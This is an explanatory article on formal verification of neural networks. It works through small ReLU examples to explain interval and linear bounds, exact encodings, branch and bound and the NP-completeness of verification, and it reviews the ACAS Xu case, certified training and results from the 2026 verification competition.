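# Formal guarantees for neural network behaviour: what can be proved, what testing can show, and how assessors judge the evidence

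## What is a formal guarantee about a neural network?

A formal guarantee about a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network, or a system containing one, has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing an image classifier on ten thousand photographs shows how it behaves on those photographs, while a proof also covers inputs that nobody has ever run, often infinitely many of them. Formal verification is the attempt to find either such a proof or an input for which the property does not hold.

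*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook (Albarghouthi, 2021), traces both neural networks and program verification back to Alan Turing. In 1948 Turing described "unorganized machines" that could learn, a simple ancestor of today's networks. In 1949 he proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. For most of the time since then, the two fields had little contact.

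### The network as a function

Verification usually starts after training has fixed the numbers inside a network. The network is then a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. If the network labels photographs, the inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer.

The function consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. In matrix form, a layer turns x into σ(Ax + b), where A holds the weights, b holds the biases, and σ is the activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones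 with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, outputting zero, so the whole function is made up of linear pieces.

Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, the second x₂ and the third −x₂, and the network's output is the first neuron plus the second minus the third. For the inputs 3 and 2, the neurons output 1, 2 and 0, so the network outputs 3. The network always outputs the larger of its two inputs, because the second neuron minus the third equals x₂, and max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ equals max(x₁, x₂). This algebra is a formal guarantee that covers every pair of real numbers.

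Bollig then keeps the network's structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, which are more like those that training produces. The inputs 3 and 2 now give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. The network still seems to return roughly the larger number, but nobody can prove or refute this until someone defines "roughly" and specifies the inputs.

### The question a verifier answers

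A specification has a precondition, which fixes a set X of inputs, and a postcondition, which fixes the acceptable outputs. For the untidy network, a specification might require the output to lie within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Every verification question has the form "Does the output f(x) satisfy the postcondition for every x in X?"

Verifiers, the programs that try to determine whether a property holds, usually check whether X contains an input x for which f(x) violates the specification, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. If no such input exists, the property holds throughout X. Any such input is a counterexample.

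The untidy network has counterexamples. For the inputs 10 and 0, its second neuron receives −1 and switches off, and the network outputs 10.853, an error far above the permitted 0.1. The counterexamples fill a thin wedge where the second number is less than about a twelfth of the first, which is just under 4% of the square of permitted inputs. If the specification covers only inputs between 5 and 10, the second neuron always stays on. Only two cases remain (x₁ larger, or x₂ at least as large), and the error stays below 0.04 in both, which proves the requirement for this smaller input set. Verifiers automate or approximate this sort of case analysis for networks with far more neurons.

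Tasks like picking the larger number are unusual because they can be defined completely. Nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog and which show a cat, and Bollig remarks that anybody who could would probably not need a neural network. For such tasks, people can write down only partial requirements, such as that small changes to a picture do not change its label, or that a robot does not turn towards an obstacle. A network can meet all of these requirements and still perform its task badly. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every input to the same class, which is perfectly robust but nearly useless. The example helps explain why Albarghouthi and others consider specification harder than verification.

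### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier can return three answers: proved, violated (with a counterexample) or unknown. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns proved or violated.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, an ordinary attack program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, because it cannot find a counterexample when none exists. But its "true" does not prove the property, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

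For safety, soundness matters more, and the field's annual competition scores tools accordingly. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A verifier can return "unknown" for two reasons. A complete verifier may reach the time limit that the competition sets for every question. An incomplete verifier computes an outer estimate of everything the network could output, and when that estimate extends beyond the acceptable region, the verifier cannot determine whether the network's actual outputs do too. Neither case is evidence against the network. Singh and colleagues describe the best current verifiers as incomplete in general, so "unknown" is a normal answer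 for large networks.

Of the two definite answers, a violation is easier for an outsider to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the output. The competition's organisers use this to settle disputes. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second has to produce an input that violates the specification. Anyone who relies on a proof is usually also relying on the verifier being correct.

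### Local and global properties

Most verification research concerns local properties, which describe how a network behaves on inputs near a particular one. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "dog", a local specification might require the same label for every slightly brighter or darker version of that photograph. This kind of requirement is called local robustness, and it holds if the network's answer stays the same for every input within a fixed distance of the given one.

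Even one such neighbourhood is far too big to test exhaustively. Albarghouthi's worked example is a picture of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1, and the specification lets each pixel move by up to 0.1. If the picture uses the usual 256 shades of grey, every pixel has at least 26 permitted values, so the neighbourhood contains more than 10^1,100 pictures. A proof covers all of them but doesn't extend to the next handwritten digit, so anyone who wants a guarantee for 100 pictures has to verify each one separately. In *Verification of the learned model*, their practical guidance for safety engineers, Grese and Pasareanu warn that local guarantees cover only small regions around individual points.

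Global properties cover the whole input space, or every input that meets some general condition, without using a reference input. For example, a global property of a network that decides on loans might require that any two applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. That guarantee would hold for applicants the bank has never met, so it is worth more than one that covers only applicants very similar to a single past customer.

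Global properties are hard to state for pictures and text. A loan application has a field for gender, while a single pixel means nothing by itself, as Singh and colleagues point out. Local robustness cannot simply be extended to all inputs either. Any classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats has a boundary between them, and pictures on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Requiring that no small change ever alter the label would therefore rule out every classifier except a useless one that gives every picture the same label. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses a definition with two tolerances, ε for the inputs and δ for the outputs. Checking it requires comparing two runs of the network, as in the loan example, whereas a local robustness check follows one run at a time around a fixed reference.

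### Three kinds of evidence

A proof is one of three kinds of evidence a developer might offer that a network behaves well. The second is a *statistical guarantee*, a bound on how often failures occur that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions about sampling. The third is an unsuccessful search for failures, in which people or programs tried hard to make the network fail. A deliberate, hostile search is usually called adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

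The untidy network shows how much these differ. A proof shows that no input between 5 and 10 can break the requirement. If a tester draws 20 points at random from the larger square, from 0 to 10, all 20 will pass about 46% of the time because the wedge of bad inputs is so thin. If 300 independent draws all passed (here they almost certainly would not), the tester could claim with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the square fails. That is a guarantee, but only about inputs drawn evenly from the square. If a user's second number is usually close to zero, most of their inputs would fall in the wedge and fail.

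A search that finds no failures is harder to evaluate as evidence. Someone who tried zero would have found a failure in this network on the first attempt, while someone who tried only pairs of similar numbers could have searched forever without finding one. Unless we know how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed, we can't put a number on how strongly an empty result supports the claim. But a single counterexample, however it was found, refutes a claim about all inputs.

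ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) divides the methods a little differently, into formal, statistical and empirical groups, with field trials and expert judgement in the empirical group. According to the report, formal methods can address whether a system always stays within its safety bounds, statistical methods whether it reaches a target rate, and empirical methods whether the behaviour people observed was satisfactory. The report also expresses doubt that tests can vary their inputs enough to provide any guarantee of performance. That doubt is right about guarantees for every input, but it seems too pessimistic about failure rates, provided that the sampling assumptions hold.

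### What a guarantee is relative to

As the small example showed, every proof of this kind depends on a specification and an input set. It also depends on a mathematical model of the network. Verifiers mostly reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in use runs on hardware that rounds. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the exact model and verifying the network in use are different problems. The competition organisers ran into the same difficulty. Whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a violation can depend on numerical details of the software that runs the network, so for 2026 they made one version of that software the standard for judging violations.

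Claims about effects in the world also depend on a model of the environment. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid another, using inputs that include their speeds and the distance and angles between them. A verifier might prove that the network advises turning right whenever the other aircraft comes from the left. But whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on how fast the first one turns, what the other one does and whether the sensors measure the distance correctly. A proof of separation needs assumptions about all of these. If one is wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the real aircraft will stay apart.

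Formal guarantees matter to assessors, the people or bodies who judge whether a system meets a safety criterion, because some maturity and assurance frameworks reserve their most demanding level for proof or evidence of similar strength. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical uses such as robotics and autonomous systems. The second part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is an international standard on using formal methods to assess robustness, and it allows for the same three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Assessors can conclude little from the phrase "formally verified" alone in a developer's file, because it can describe both a classifier whose label is stable around 100 test pictures and a controller that can never issue a forbidden command.

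## How is a property of a neural network proved?

To prove a property, a verifier usually computes a bound on the network's output that holds for every permitted input, and compares that bound with the specification. If the bound is too loose to settle whether the property holds, the verifier can take more time to compute a tighter one, or split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each separately. In a ReLU network, all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because everything else is linear and linear functions are easy to bound.

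A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the main methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The specification requires y to be at most 2.5. This is true, since y never rises above 2.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it, and works forward one layer at a time:

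1. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1].
2. The sum z₁ is lowest when both inputs are −1 and highest when both are 1, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The difference z₂ has the same range.
3. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends of each range. Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2].
4. Their sum y lies in [0, 4].

Since 4 is more than 2.5, the verifier answers "unknown".

The same steps work for a layer of any size. If the layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, the sums Ax + b have midpoints Ac + b and half-widths |A|r, where |A| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Bounding every layer this way takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

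The bound is sound but loose. h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ can reach 2 only when x₂ is −1. Both cannot happen at once, but the two ranges do not show which inputs produce their extremes. In a deep network, every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and the excess often grows until the final bound is useless.

Interval propagation is a simple form of abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing programs by calculating with shapes that enclose whole sets of numbers. More elaborate shapes give tighter bounds but take more computation. Researchers designed new shapes for neural networks because some classical ones from program analysis, such as octagons and general polyhedra, suit networks poorly. Singh and colleagues explain that this is because networks contain many nonlinear steps and usually no loops.

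### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each neuron by a formula in the inputs instead of by a fixed number. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU is flat up to 0 and then rises to 2. The straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2) is never below the graph, so h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for both neurons. In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). If the whole range of z is on one side of zero, the neuron is *stable* (always on or always off for these inputs), and the verifier can treat it as exactly linear.

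Substituting the two lines into the output gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which the interval calculation did not take into account. The cancellation lowers the bound from 4 to 3, which is still not enough to prove the claim.

CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, starts from the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line for a neuron that pushes the output up and a lower line for one that pushes it down. It does the reverse to bound the output from below. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line, but the choice can greatly affect the bound. In the example, α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only y ≥ −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to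 tighten the bounds. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a MathWorks guide for MATLAB users, says that α-CROWN needs more memory and time than CROWN and that both algorithms are incomplete.

Better slopes can't lower the upper bound of 3, though. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both z₁ and z₂ equal 1, and the relaxation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5 each, which gives an output of 3. The real network outputs 2 there. Even the tightest linear constraints on each neuron separately allow this impossible point, so a tighter bound requires considering the neurons together or splitting the problem into cases.

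*Zonotopes* and *star sets* are two other common shapes. In a zonotope, each quantity is a midpoint plus multiples of shared terms that vary between −1 and 1, and each unstable ReLU adds a new term to cover the approximation error. In the example, y becomes 1 + e₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2, where e₁ is x₁ and the ReLUs contribute e₃ and e₄, so y lies between −1 and 3. Star sets use the same form but add linear inequalities that the terms must satisfy. They can therefore exactly describe the part of a set on which a neuron is on, though finding a bound then generally requires solving a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints).

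### Exact encodings

Verifiers can also describe the network without any approximation and hand the description to a general solver. Mixed-integer programming does this with linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For the example's neurons the constraints are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

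With a = 1, the constraints force h = z and z ≥ 0. With a = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. Together, the two cases define the ReLU function exactly, so a solver that maximises y under these constraints finds the true maximum of 2, which proves the claim.

The solver first lets the switches take fractional values. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, the same upper line as before, and the first answer is again 3, with both switches at 0.75. The solver then tries fixing switches at 0 or 1. The first answer depends heavily on how narrow the ranges for z are. If z₁ and z₂ were known only to lie between −100 and 100, it would be 101. For smaller networks, the leading verifier α,β-CROWN combines a mixed-integer encoding with ranges from α-CROWN, as its developers explain in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

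The other exact approach comes from satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. SMT solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. The obvious encoding treats every ReLU as a choice between on and off, which can produce 2ⁿ separate problems for n neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided much of this splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Their solver treats z and h as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. If it had to find an input with y ≥ 2.5 in the example, it might proceed like this:

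1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too low, the solver raises it to 2.5 by setting h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 0.5.
2. Now h₁ is 2 but z₁ is 0. Raising z₁ to 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1.
3. This leaves z₂ at 0 while h₂ is 0.5. Raising z₂ to 0.5 without changing z₁ would require x₁ = 1.25, which is out of range.
4. Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.5 repairs z₂ but lowers z₁ to 1.5, so it no longer matches h₁.

The repairs never end because no such input exists. Once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron a set number of times (five in the original experiments), it splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off.

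If a solution exists, repairs alone may find it. In a worked example from Katz and colleagues, a small network returns its input unchanged, and the solver looks for an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output of at least 0.5. It finds 0.5 without splitting. The solver also tightens the range of each variable as it runs, which can show that a neuron is stable. On the aircraft networks described below, the solver often needed to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

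Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about those networks, with a limit of four hours. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, quickly solved the three queries where it could avoid splitting into cases, but ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

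### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with exact case splitting. The verifier first bounds the whole problem, then splits only where the bound is too loose:

1. Linear relaxation of the whole problem gives y ≤ 3, which is too high, so the verifier splits on the sign of z₁.
2. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 2. This branch needs no further work.
3. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. Relaxing h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still be 3, so the verifier splits this branch on the sign of z₂.
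4. If z₂ ≥ 0 as well, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
5. If z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The highest bound in any final branch is 2, so the claim holds. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but the verifier needed only three final branches because a simple bound settled the case z₁ ≤ 0 without a further split. In a large network, one early bound can remove an enormous number of combinations. Verifiers also run the network on inputs that seem likely to violate the claim, since a single violation ends the search. If a branch fixes every neuron as on or off, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks.

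A verifier can use the condition that defines a branch to improve the bound. Suppose it wants a lower bound on y in the branch where z₁ ≥ 0. Since h₂ is never negative, y ≥ x₁ + x₂. The minimum of x₁ + x₂ over the whole square of inputs is −2, but this occurs at a point outside the branch. Inside the branch, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the verifier can subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from the bound for any positive β and still have a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0. The β-CROWN algorithm optimises such multipliers for all the splits together, which avoids solving a linear program for every branch.

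A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting the example's square into the half with x₁ ≤ 0 and the two quarters with x₁ ≥ 0 makes the ranges narrower and the relaxation tighter. The half gives y ≤ 4/3, and each quarter gives y ≤ 2.5, which is just enough for the proof. Input splitting works well when a network has only a few inputs. MathWorks uses it with α,β-CROWN on aircraft networks with five inputs. A photograph has thousands of pixels, which is too many to split this way.

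Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition, as in the previous year, ran linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) inside a branch-and-bound search. A GPU can calculate bounds for many branches at once because the calculations for different branches don't depend on each other.

### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Every exact method may have to consider exponentially many cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can always avoid this. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and here checking a counterexample only requires running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

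The proof shows how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a ReLU network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each with three terms joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For example:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. A clause is true when its three terms add up to at least 1. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − sum) is then 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. For the three clauses this gives:

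- t₁ = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b)
- t₂ = 1 − ReLU(a − b − c)
- t₃ = 1 − ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

The network outputs t = t₁ + t₂ + t₃, and t is 3 exactly when all the clauses are true. Setting b to 1 and the others to 0 gives t = 3, so the formula has a solution. Setting only a to 1 makes t₂ zero and t equal to 2.

However, the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, whatever the formula. The construction therefore needs a second output s, the sum of v − ReLU(2v − 1) over all variables v. For v between 0 and 1, this expression equals v up to 0.5 and 1 − v above it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. Requiring s ≤ 0 therefore forces every variable to be 0 or 1. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step accepts every value from 0 to 1, but the theorem holds with this one.) The formula has a solution exactly when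 some input gives t ≥ 3 and s ≤ 0, so a complete verifier could solve any 3-SAT problem. The network needs only one neuron per clause and two per variable, so the translation is quick.

This result concerns the worst case. Unless fast algorithms exist for every problem in NP, every complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks, but these need not be networks that anyone would train. Tools can solve even some networks that encode logic puzzles. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas written as ReLU networks, each with up to 100 variables and so up to about 10³⁰ possible assignments. In 2026 four tools answered all 100 correctly. The result also does not apply to incomplete methods, since interval bounds and CROWN take polynomial time on any ReLU network.

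In practice, the difficulty depends heavily on the weights, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. The same competition included networks made with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes its properties harder to verify.

NP-completeness also helps explain why proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. A branch-and-bound proof includes the bound for every final branch, of which there may be millions. No general method is known for making such proofs short. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

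### Decidable and undecidable networks

For feed-forward ReLU networks, there is an exact algorithm that always finishes. Bollig shows this by translating questions about the networks into linear real arithmetic, a logical language that combines linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence in this language is true. Besides bounds on an output, the language can express whether two networks choose the same label for every input in a set, or whether a network correctly sorts every list of a given length.

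Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and feed their internal state back into the next step. Bollig covers the undecidability of their emptiness problem, which is to determine whether a network accepts at least one input sequence. No algorithm can do this correctly for every recurrent network.

The standard argument relies on the idealised conditions of exact arithmetic and no limit on the number of steps. With exact arithmetic, a single number q can store a stack of bits. The empty stack is 0, and adding a bit b to the top changes q to (q + 2b + 1)/4. If the top bit is 1, q is at least 3/4, and if it is 0, q is less than 1/2. The network can therefore read, add and remove bits using only linear operations and ReLUs. Two such stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether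 it eventually stops.

The argument fails if either condition is removed. A recurrent ReLU network that runs for at most 50 steps is equivalent to a feed-forward network made of 50 copies of the original, so the methods above apply. Ordinary hardware lacks the necessary precision, because each bit on the stack takes two binary digits, so 1,000 bits would need a number 2,000 binary digits long. With fixed precision, the network has finitely many states, so a search through them would eventually end, though perhaps not in a useful amount of time.

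### ACAS Xu, the first serious case

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes.

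Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

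Engineers had previously tested this kind of system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that for networks, which take continuous inputs, such testing could not rule out bad advice between the tested points. They checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. Properties 3 and 4 state that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. They used Reluplex to prove both properties for all 42 networks tested, which took about eight hours for property 3 and three and a half for property 4.

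Some properties were false. Property 2 states that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. This behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

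The networks are now a standard competition benchmark. It has 186 queries because properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks. In 2026, three tools answered every query within its 116-second limit. The table compares Reluplex with one of them, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List. The table matches the competition's numbered queries to the properties by their order.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
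|---|---|---|
| 1: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | proved for 41 networks in 110 hours, no answer for 4 | proved for all 45 in just over a minute |
| 5: the advice is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6: the advice is "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
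| 7: the network never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large | no answer | counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| 8: the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left" | counterexample in 11 hours | counterexample in 1.4 seconds |

PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so part of the speed-up comes from better hardware rather than better algorithms. A timeout doesn't show whether a property is true or false. Property 7, which had timed out, is false, and α,β-CROWN now finds a counterexample in about 0.4 seconds. The newer results also show that properties 3 and 4 each fail on exactly three networks, which must be the three that the 2017 experiments left out.

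The time a proof takes can depend as much on the size of the input set as on the size of the network. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five points in one ACAS Xu network. For one point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took about four hours.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

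The weights determine how loose the bounds are, so developers can train a network to have tight ones. This is *certified training*. With interval bounds, one training step for an image classifier works as follows:

1. The program takes a training picture and the range within which each pixel may change.
2. It propagates these ranges through the network to get a lowest and highest possible score for every label.
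3. It combines the lowest score for the correct label with the highest score for each of the others. This is at least as bad as anything the network can actually do within the permitted range.
4. It calculates the usual training error from these pessimistic scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

If the correct label still ranks first with the pessimistic scores, the calculation proves that the network is robust around that picture. Adversarial training instead searches for a misleading version of each picture and trains the network on it. This can make a network more robust without tightening its bounds, so a verifier may still be unable to prove the improvement.

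The example network shows why tight bounds can reduce accuracy. Suppose training replaced it with y = 2·ReLU(x₁). Interval propagation would then give y ≤ 2 without relaxation or splitting. The two networks agree whenever x₁ is at least as large as the absolute value of x₂, but the new one does not depend on x₂. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the original outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 0. If the task depends on that difference, the network that is easier to verify performs worse.

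Many current methods compromise by combining the interval-based error with the error from adversarial training. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained with one such method, MTL-IBP, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinarily trained networks can exceed 95% accuracy on it. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in every pixel value classified 83.54% of the test pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.04%. The same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.19% correctly, with a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

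A wider version of the first network classified more pictures correctly (85.37%) but had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. The wider network isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier, limited to 1,000 seconds per picture, ran out of time on 14.33% of the test pictures, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. If both networks were robust on all their undecided pictures, the wider one would score higher, with 74.61% against 72.62%.

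## How large a network can be verified today?

Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (its weights and biases), but have left many questions about networks with about 70,000 unanswered. Size matters less than how many inputs may vary and by how much, what kinds of layers the network has, and how its developers trained it. The annual verification competition offers the broadest evidence, although its headline totals are easy to misread.

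### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on the 24 benchmarks of the competition's main track. Together these contain 3,373 questions about whether a particular property holds for a particular network, and they cover 467 networks. Every tool ran on a single rented cloud machine, with or without a GPU. Most benchmarks had a total time limit of about six hours or less, which left between 20 seconds and 20 minutes for a typical question. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, then added up each tool's points across the benchmarks.

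| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled, of 3,373 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 2,344.0 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 665.3 |

The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines known techniques (bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming) with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers call "maybe new". A coding agent can evidently bring a small team close to the state of the art quickly. But vibecheck did not extend what verifiers can prove, since it did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any of the 24 benchmarks.

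The organisers use SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, as a baseline. It runs an ordinary attack to look for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are too loose. Without a GPU or any splitting into cases, it found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the added complexity of the leading tools is mostly needed for proofs.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of all questions, but almost a third of the questions (1,080) concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. It settled all of these, and 2,084 of the other 2,293, or 91%. Scores can also be misleading, because they only compare tools with each other. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where no tool proved anything, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points for finding counterexamples in 36 of 45 questions.

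For the same reason, the totals cannot measure progress since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 16 main benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600 rather than 2,400. α,β-CROWN won that year too, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT in 2026, but it had also moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU. The organisers hope to add benchmarks designed for comparing results from year to year.

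### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, a well-known classifier for photographs. The table sets it beside several much smaller networks.

| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 inputs, each from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
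| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | all 3,072 pixel values, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Drone stability network | 275 | 6 inputs | 80 of 80 |

All 18 VGG16 results are proofs, but in some of the questions only a few pixels can change. VGG16's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, at every position in the picture. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The effect spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with exact values for almost all first-layer neurons. The benchmark's description doesn't specify how much the pixel values may change, so the 18 proofs do not establish that VGG16 resists changes of any particular size. The VGG16 questions also had an average time limit of 20 minutes, twelve times the limit for the transformer questions.

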